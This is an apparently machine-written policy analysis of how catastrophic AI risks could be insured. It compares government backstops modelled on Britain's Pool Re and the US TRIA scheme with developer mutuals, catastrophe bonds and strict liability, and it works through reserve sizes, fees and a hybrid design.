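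After a disaster, the government would therefore have to find the money elsewhere, as the British Treasury would. No government could compensate anyone for human extinction, one of the risks Trout has in mind. For that risk, the programme amounts to a tax that discourages dangerous training runs, and Trout accepts that description.

### Proposals that put the state on top

Under most later proposals, the government would pay only after several layers of private money ran out. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, creating an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and having the federal government reinsure the rare extreme ones. It draws on American precedents, including the nuclear law and terrorism insurance.

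Trout and colleagues also favour layers of cover like those for nuclear power. In return for its backing, the government could require better security and more openness from developers, and perhaps charge a premium. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private company could produce, from its classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop but delay it until there are better data on AI losses. The law would define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. As a warning of what happens without such definitions, CSIS cites the drug company Merck, which spent years in court, with about $1.4 billion at stake, over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war that its insurers could refuse to cover.

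Trout and colleagues give layers of $500 million and $13 billion for the nuclear scheme, and they label the proportions in their own diagram for AI as illustrative. CSIS, however, says they sketch a private layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions for AI. Neither report works out the size of the government's layer or gives a price for it.

The CSIS proposal is also the one that draws on Pool Re, but only as an example of a government stepping in when reinsurers withdraw. CSIS prefers the nuclear law as a model for the structure of an AI scheme. Trout's 2024 papers cite only the nuclear law and TRIA. These proposals therefore draw little on the British combination of a large reserve and a yearly fee.

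### Proposals that make the industry pay

Other proposals would rely on the industry or on investors. Under Trout's 2025 proposal, the few leading developers would have to carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe insurance and could not buy it from their own subsidiaries. Because ordinary insurers would not supply that much, the developers would have a strong reason to form a mutual insurer. If they refused to form one, the government could force insurers to offer the cover jointly, probably at a higher price.

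Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, return to the idea of a mutual, whose members would have reason to enforce safety standards and review one another's accidents because their own money would be at stake. The American nuclear industry already has such a mutual, and its members must also join a body that inspects their plants. That body once helped force out a utility's chief executive by sending the company's board the warnings that managers had ignored.

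In Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes that if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. He models the scheme, which needs no fund, on the American associations that make surviving insurers cover the claims of failed ones. A related article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers would then share safety technology, since each would gain from making its rivals safer.

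The weakness is that all the developers could be in financial trouble at once. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could cause AI investment to crash. Developers would then face an enormous bill just as their share prices collapsed and lenders withdrew.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds, which avoid that problem because investors hand over the money in advance. But this makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also know much less about a model than the developer selling them the risk.

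The table compares six of the proposals by when they collect money and what they charge for the state's promise.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Who pays | When the money is collected | Fee for the state's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's government insurance | A disaster too large for private insurers | The government | Fees before the loss, spent on research | Based on risk |
| Layers (Trout and colleagues) | Losses above the private layers | Insurers, then developers, then the government | Partly before, partly after | Possibly a premium |
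| Layers (CSIS) | A certified model failure above a set loss | Insurers, then developers, then the government | Partly before, partly after | None proposed |
| Mutual | A catastrophe its policies cover | Developers | Before | No state promise |
| Friedman's shared liability | Damages beyond one developer's means | Other developers | After | No state promise |
| Catastrophe bonds | A disaster defined in the bond | Investors | Before | No state promise |

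### What governments have done

None of these proposals has become law in the United States. The state measures that CSIS describes deal with audits, incident reports and liability. Connecticut, for example, will start licensing private bodies to verify AI systems in July 2027, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in court. CSIS recommends this model. Fathom, the non-profit organisation that developed it, sponsored the CSIS report.

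In its response to a US Treasury consultation on terrorism insurance, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that TRIA does not suit cyber losses and that Congress should create a separate federal reinsurance programme for them (FDD, 2026). This programme could presumably cover some attacks carried out by AI, but it would not cover other AI failures, such as thousands of faulty medical diagnoses.

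China has gone further towards state support. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. The aim is to speed up the use of AI. A state-controlled insurer already sells cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content.

### Would a backstop subsidise dangerous development?

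*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes the main political objection, warning that state-backed compensation could leave the public with the losses while developers keep the profits, and could encourage governments to compete by weakening their rules. It adds that few scholars want the state to carry the whole cost unless the state is closely involved in creating the risk.

Supporters of backstops share some of this worry. Trout and colleagues call TRIA a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. A flat charge would not solve the problem. In a 2025 article, Trout expects companies to be least careful under national compensation funds such as the American one for oil spills, which charges the same tax on every barrel however safely a company ships it.

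The usual reply, as with other disasters, is that the government would end up paying anyway, so it should set its conditions in advance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that the major developers may already be counting on a rescue, which amounts to a subsidy.

That is a good argument for a backstop with a price and strict conditions, but not for a free one. Developers cannot be sure of a rescue today, so if the government promised one in law without charging for it, the subsidy would become larger and more certain.

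### Would full liability be better?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, who must compensate their victims even if they were careful. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

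Ordinary liability cannot deter a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, so Weil wants courts to add punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest a larger danger. Suppose a model causes $10 million of harm in an incident that had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. The expected loss from the larger disaster was $1 billion, and the court could add that amount to the damages. Developers would pay for extreme risks before a disaster bankrupted them, without a taxpayer guarantee.

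Trout doubts that this would work. American courts might find such damages unconstitutional, and juries would have to guess the 1% figure. The catastrophe may also come without a smaller accident first. Developers might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research.

The first three points are serious, but Trout's own scheme also needs someone to estimate the 1%. The choice is partly between asking a jury after an accident and asking experts before one. Experts seem likely to do better, and the developer would have their estimate before training the model. A government could also combine the two approaches by charging developers a fee and still letting courts punish near misses.

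### Can insurers make AI safer?

Many of these proposals assume that insurers will make developers more careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, think its record is discouraging. Cyber insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections. Trout's best example comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers had very little data but estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report of the time put it at 1 in 20,000.

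This shows that insurers can sometimes price a new danger well when their own money is at risk. It is weaker evidence that insurers reduce the danger, because a powerful federal regulator also oversees nuclear plants. Reactor designs also change slowly, while AI developers release new models every few months.

### Will private cover grow without help?

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two specialists in insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyber risk. The new products from CFC and AIUC support their argument, since neither company needed a government guarantee.

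CSIS answers that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that businesses are adopting AI too quickly to wait that long. It adds that if the optimists are right, a backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a government guarantee can be valuable even if it is never used, and Pool Re has paid the British Treasury £2.37 billion for one.

Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary claims. A market that can pay a $50 million claim over a faulty customer-service agent could grow steadily as insurers learn from experience. But insurers would learn little from such claims about a $50 billion loss that struck thousands of customers at once.

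For the same reason, the database of AI incidents that CSIS wants before any backstop may not be enough to design one. Thousands of reports of false answers and mistaken payments would help to price small claims, but they would include few or no catastrophes. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests a more direct method, in which the government would have insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. Insurers would learn how much silent cover they had sold, and Congress would have at least a rough idea of what it was being asked to guarantee.

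## What a reserve and a fee would look like for AI

The published proposals draw little on Pool Re, so this section gives a new analysis of how its design would apply to AI. Any argument below without a named source is part of that analysis. The table lists the parts of Pool Re's design, how TRIA handles each and the difficulty that AI adds.

| Part of the design | Pool Re | TRIA | What AI changes |
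|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved in advance | £7.4bn over 33 years | None | A severe loss may come before the fund is large |
| Who shares the losses | More than 100 insurers | Insurers, then all buyers of commercial insurance | A few rival developers, who also create the risk |
| Fee for the state's promise | Half of premiums, a quarter of profit | None | There is no loss record to price from |
| Reward for precautions | 10% at most, apparently until 2025 | None from the government | Developers control much of the danger |
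| Who certifies an event | The Treasury, with appeal to a tribunal | The Treasury secretary | The cause matters more than the motive |
| The largest losses | Unlimited loan | $100bn cap | No industry might be able to repay them |

### Building $50 billion

Trout and colleagues treat losses above about $50 billion as almost uninsurable by private companies, so $50 billion is a reasonable size for a fund. A fund that size would be about five times Pool Re's reserve.

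Suppose developers pay the same amount, P, at the end of each year, and the fund earns a fixed return, r. After n years the fund holds:

P × ((1 + r)^n − 1) ÷ r

At a 5% return over five years, P is multiplied by 5.53, which is more than five because the earlier payments earn returns. Dividing $50 billion by 5.53 gives a yearly payment of about $9 billion. The next table gives the yearly payment for other periods.

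| Years to reach $50bn | Yearly payment | Total paid in | Earned by investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $24.4bn | $48.8bn | $1.2bn |
| 5 | $9.0bn | $45.2bn | $4.8bn |
| 10 | $4.0bn | $39.8bn | $10.2bn |
| 33 | $0.6bn | $20.6bn | $29.4bn |

The technology industry could afford $9 billion a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports investment plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together these come to about $740 billion, and $9 billion is 1.2% of that.

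This comparison makes the payment look a little easier than it would be. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced models. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more on investment in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, so they would have to borrow the money or build slightly less. But the cost is clearly not what prevents a fund.

Pool Re took 33 years to build its £7.4 billion reserve, and much of the money came from investment returns. A fund that had to fill up in five years would get only about a tenth of its money from returns. If it earned nothing, developers would need to pay $10 billion a year instead of $9 billion, so its managers would have little reason to make risky investments.

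The managers of an AI reserve would have a strong reason to avoid technology shares. On 30 October 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending. An AI catastrophe could cause far larger losses, and a fund that held those shares would shrink just as the claims arrived. Even a fund that tracks the whole American stock market would have this problem, because a few technology companies make up so much of that market.

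Under TRIA's approach, the government would save nothing in advance and collect the money after a disaster. If it paid $50 billion after an AI disaster and had to recover 140% of that, it would need to collect $70 billion. A 3% surcharge on the commercial insurance that TRIA covers would raise about $8.7 billion a year, so recovery would take about eight years. This is almost as much each year as the developers would pay into a fund, but it would come from every business with a covered policy, including those that had never used AI.

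Paying in advance may also make companies more careful. Trout points out that American nuclear operators have had to cover one another's largest losses since 1975, but they pay only after an accident. They did not form a mutual or police one another effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums up front. The accident alone could explain the change, so this is only modest evidence for a reserve.

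### The years before the reserve is large

Five years may be too long to wait. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace even the best human researchers at an AI company, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

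These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will cause a disaster, and they can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a scheme that works only if nothing goes wrong before 2032.

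If developers made their first payment at the end of 2027, the fund would hold $9 billion at that point, $18.5 billion a year later and $28.5 billion at the end of 2029. A $50 billion loss in 2028 would exceed the fund by $41 billion, and only a government could promise in advance to lend that much.

This loan would be safer than the Treasury's loan to Pool Re in one respect, because developers could repay it faster. After a £20 billion terrorist attack, Pool Re would owe about 26 years' worth of its premiums. If developers kept paying $9 billion a year, they could repay $41 billion with 5% interest in a little over five years.

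The fund might not need the loan if claims were paid out slowly. Suppose the $50 billion came from lawsuits that courts settled at $10 billion a year for five years. The first $9 billion and later payments into the fund would cover them, much as later premiums covered the Bishopsgate claims. But some victims would wait five years for their money, and if a failure stopped thousands of businesses at once, they would need the money much sooner.

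A promise to lend can also come before the rest of the scheme is ready. In early 1993, British insurers kept selling terrorism cover based on an announcement and some letters, before Pool Re had a contract. A government could likewise promise to lend to an AI fund while developers argued over its rules, but it would lose some of its power to set conditions by promising first.

### A mutual of rivals

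Pool Re's members are insurers who share a risk that terrorists create, whereas the members of a developers' mutual would create the risk themselves while competing to build the same technology.

A mutual has some advantages, because developers understand their own technology better than an outside insurer does and could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear operators do. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals.

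A mutual could also reduce a danger known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five well-meaning developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release it. Trout thinks a mutual, whose members elect its board, comes closest in practice to giving competitors a vote on one another's behaviour.

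The same vote would let developers obstruct a competitor. When American nuclear operators formed their mutual, most were utilities with local monopolies, so they gained little if another company's plant stood idle. An AI developer, however, could win customers while a rival waited for approval. Members might also agree to be lenient, because a strict rule would delay them all.

Liability law affects which of these happens. Under negligence law, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore save money by keeping standards low. The insurer would have much less reason to do this if developers had to pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

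Competition law would be another difficulty. The Office of Fair Trading found that Pool Re's rules restricted competition even though its members were only sharing a risk. In an AI pool, leading developers would also decide what safety work a newcomer had to do to get cover. Trout thinks a law requiring the insurance could protect cooperation on safety from competition cases, but the government would then need to stop members from using the pool's rules to keep others out.

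A group with fewer members also depends more on each one. If one of five equal members fails, the group loses a fifth of its income, compared with 1% if it had 100 members. After a disaster, the member most likely to fail is the one that caused it.

A closer copy of Pool Re would be a pool of the insurers that cover businesses using AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI losses insurers cover, lists this as a possible structure but notes that it would be hard to define. Insurers can hand all their terrorism business to Pool Re because a certificate distinguishes terrorism from an ordinary fire. But almost any business might use AI somewhere, and the AI's mistakes would be mixed up with those of the staff.

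However, a pool for users would be much better at compensation than a developers' mutual, because it could pay even when the developer was bankrupt or abroad, or had published the model for anyone to download. Pool Re can likewise pay for a damaged building even if the bomber is never found, because the owner has insurance. But the insurers in a users' pool would have little power to make the model safer. A developers' mutual would be better for prevention, so a government might reasonably want both.

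### Setting a fee without a loss record

Trout reviewed how insurers had priced catastrophes and found that they did fairly well with dangers they had anticipated. Life insurers plan for pandemics, and COVID-19 did them little harm, but insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. After the September 11 attacks, the price of each dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

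Anyone setting an AI fee should therefore start with a long list of possible disasters. Experts could at least argue about the probability of a listed disaster, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but a failure nobody had imagined would add nothing to the fee. Trout suggests making insurers search regularly for new threats, which would help, but they would still miss some.

The fee would be uncertain even for a disaster on the list. Suppose the fund holds $50 billion and the government guarantees the next $50 billion. The table shows what the yearly fee might be under different assumptions.

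| Basis for the fee | Yearly fee for $50bn of cover |
|---|---|
| The government pays it all once in 500 years | $0.1bn |
| The government pays it all once in 50 years | $1bn |
| The 1.9% rate that Pool Re pays private reinsurers | $0.95bn |
| The 6% to 10% that Trout expects insurers to ask for AI | $3bn to $5bn |

The highest figure is fifty times the lowest. The first two rows overstate what a loan would cost the government if developers repaid it. Even $5 billion, though, is less than 1% of the four technology companies' planned investment. The largest developers would hardly notice if the government charged somewhat too much, but charging far too little would subsidize the danger. The government should therefore err on the high side, while charging less to small developers whose models pose little risk.

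### Whether Pool Re's formula would follow the danger

Pool Re pays the Treasury half of its premiums, so this part of the fee reflects the risk only as well as the premiums do. In a developers' mutual, members would have a reason to set premiums too low. If they cut premiums from $9 billion to $5 billion a year, the government's half would fall from $4.5 billion to $2.5 billion. The reserve would also grow more slowly, so the government would be more likely to have to lend.

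A large fee would also leave less money for the reserve. If the government took half of what developers paid, they would have to pay $18 billion a year for $9 billion to reach the fund. Michael Heseltine wanted only a minimal charge in 1992 because a larger fund would protect taxpayers, and that argument is stronger for a fund that has to grow quickly.

The share of profit would be a worse measure of danger. At Pool Re it mostly follows investment returns, and it would fall to zero after a year of heavy claims, even though everyone had just learned that the danger was real. A share of the developers' own profits would not be better, because a careful company that made money would pay more than a reckless one that lost money.

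A charge on computing power, one part of Trout's 2024 proposal, would at least rise when developers trained larger models. Trout later argues that charges based on even such rough measures of scale can lead companies to do less of a risky activity, though not to do it more carefully. That would be useful if, as Trout believes, competition leads developers to release products sooner and more widely than is good for society. But a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same as one with none if both used the same amount of computing power.

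TRIA avoids all these problems by charging no fee, but a fee might make developers more careful. Charging a percentage of the sum the government might have to lend would be better than either method. At 1%, developers would pay $890 million a year for a promise of up to $89 billion, and $480 million a year once the fund had grown enough to reduce the promise to $48 billion. They would therefore save money by filling the fund sooner, and the percentage could also depend on their safety.

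### Discounts that matter more

An AI developer has far more control over its risk than Pool Re's policyholders have over theirs. The developer decides what a model can do, how to test it and when to release it, although criminals may still steal or misuse the model. An office owner can improve the locks but has little influence over whether terrorists attack London.

Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The results varied widely even though the models were of similar age and ability, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. Copyright infringement is far from a catastrophic risk, but if safeguards differ that much for one risk, a single price for every developer would be hard to defend.

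Insurance for American anaesthetists shows what larger discounts might do. From the 1980s, insurers and the profession studied past claims to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that many people credit this work with much of the improvement, but medical technology was also improving, so the discounts probably explain only part of it. The insurers and the profession could also learn from a steady supply of claims, which an AI fund would ideally never have.

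If five developers shared the $9 billion equally, each would pay $1.8 billion a year, and a 10% discount would save each of them $180 million. That could pay for 180 safety researchers at $1 million each, whereas the discount in the earlier Pool Re example covered less than four weeks of a security guard's wages.

If releasing a model a month early were worth $1 billion to a developer, however, $180 million would make up for only about five days' delay. For the most dangerous models, the insurer would need to be able to refuse cover, and the law would have to forbid training or release without it.

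Outsiders would also have to do the checks. VSAT let companies assess their own security, which did little harm when the reward was small. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, and much better information than its insurer, would have a strong incentive to rate itself too highly. Inspectors would need access to the model and to the people who tested it. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators let inspection results affect what they paid their mutual insurer, and AI developers could do the same.

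A yearly inspection would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks a coding agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow about eightfold during a one-year policy. Inspections would make more sense before each large training run and each important release.

Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers should pay out only if customers keep up good practices. But if a developer ignored the rules and the fund refused to pay, the victims would lose their compensation. It would be fairer for the fund to pay them first and then recover what it could from the developer.

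### Who would decide that AI caused the loss

Terrorism certificates depend largely on who carried out an attack and why, but an AI certificate would depend on what caused the loss, which may be much harder to establish. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* contrasts a hurricane, which has a name and a measurable strength, with the failure of a widely used model, which has no such outside signal and no obvious scale of severity. According to the paper, a government backstop would likely rely on an official certificate and a minimum total of insured losses.

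Suppose an update makes a model misread drug doses, and 3,000 hospitals use software built on that model. The developer might blame the software company, which might blame hospitals for skipping their own checks. Trout and colleagues warn that without system logs and details of the training data, insurers cannot trace an error to its source. Developers would have to keep these records to get cover.

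An independent body, like those that investigate air crashes, would suit this case better than the present British or American method. Each country's treasury would be deciding whether to expose itself to a large loan, and might hesitate to blame an important national company. The independent body would probably not finish within the British Treasury's 21 days, so the fund should be able to make early payments on a provisional finding.

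The law would also have to specify when an AI event happened. A bombing happens on a known date, but a developer might train a faulty model in 2027 and release it in 2028, and the harm might come to light only in 2030. Using the release date would be simplest, because the insurer would have just inspected the model and set a price for insuring it.

Some events would fall under both Pool Re and the AI fund. If terrorists used AI to destroy a factory's machinery, for example, its owner might have a claim on both. One of them should have to pay first and settle with the other later, so that the owner does not wait years while they argue.

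### Losses too large to repay

Trout and colleagues write that the worst AI disasters could cause hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in damage. The next table assumes that the fund holds its full $50 billion and that the government covers any damage above that with a loan, which developers repay over ten years at 5% interest.

| Total loss | Government lends | Yearly repayment | Compared with $740bn of investment |
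|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $50bn | $6.5bn | 0.9% |
| $200bn | $150bn | $19.4bn | 2.6% |
| $1,000bn | $950bn | $123bn | 17% |

On paper, the industry could repay even the $200 billion loss, but the last column assumes that companies would invest as much after the disaster as before it. The history of nuclear power suggests they would not. Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011, as Trout recounts. If a government shut down AI models after a disaster, it would cut off the income needed for repayment.

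Pool Re would still have customers after an attack on London, because people in Manchester would still own buildings and need to insure them. An AI fund, by contrast, would be collecting its money from the industry that had just failed. The government could charge businesses in general, as TRIA does, but they would then be paying for the developers' mistake.

Repayment would be meaningless in a disaster that threatened human survival, and only prevention would help. Lifland and colleagues think developers are not on track to control AI that surpasses human researchers, and call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If they are right, a government would have to restrict the technology directly, and insurance could only supplement those restrictions.

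### A hybrid design

A plausible scheme would model its reserve on Pool Re's, its cap and fallback surcharge on TRIA's, and its inspections on those in nuclear power. The numbers below are illustrative.

The developer responsible would pay the first $2 billion of any loss and could insure perhaps a quarter of that privately. A mutual of the leading developers would cover the next part from a reserve, to which they would contribute $9 billion a year until it reached $50 billion. Each member's contribution would depend on how much computing power it used and on the results of outside inspections. From the first day, the government would promise to lend whatever else was needed, up to a total loss of $100 billion.

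Each year, developers would pay the government 1% of the amount it might have to lend. As with Pool Re, the government would return past fees before lending new money, though the table leaves this out because the sums would be small. The table compares a loss in early 2029, after two years of contributions, with a larger loss in 2032, when the fund is full.

| Who pays | $40bn loss in 2029 | $120bn loss in 2032 |
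|---|---|---|
| The developer responsible | $2bn | $2bn |
| The mutual's reserve | $18.5bn | $50bn |
| Government loan | $19.5bn | $48bn |
| Nobody has promised to pay | nothing | $20bn |

If members kept contributing $9 billion a year, they would repay the first loan in two to three years and the second in a little over six. If contributions fell by half, repaying the first would take about five years. If they fell to $1 billion a year, they would barely cover the interest. In that case, the government would need the power to surcharge businesses that buy AI services, since they have at least benefited from the technology.

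This dependence on the industry's health is the design's most serious weakness. A surcharge only partly solves it, because customers might stop buying too. Filling the reserve early helps more, because the money is already there when the industry gets into trouble. For the same reason, the reserve should belong to a separate company whose assets neither a bankrupt member's creditors nor the government could take. The Treasury's controls over Pool Re's reserve suggest that the protection from the government may be hard to keep.

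The inspectors could become another weak point. Five companies would supply most of the mutual's income and employ most of the people qualified to judge their models. The government could appoint some of the board and run its own tests, but it would compete with the same companies for staff.

The scheme would also miss some developers. A foreign company might refuse to join, and nobody can collect yearly contributions for a model that people have already downloaded. The government could bar uninsured developers from its market, but that would not stop an attack from abroad. Victims of these developers' models would need compensation from the users' pool, which would have to charge ordinary businesses.

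The government might not keep to this cap, or to any cap, after a disaster that left victims $20 billion short, as in the second example. Without a cap, however, it would be promising developers a loan of any size before knowing what they would build.

The scheme should change as insurers learn more. Trout recommends an expiry date, or terms that gradually make private companies carry more of the risk. TRIA has expiry dates, and insurers have prepared to withdraw cover each time its renewal was late. Raising the developer's share from $2 billion by a set amount each year would avoid that, provided the government could pause the increases if private cover disappeared.
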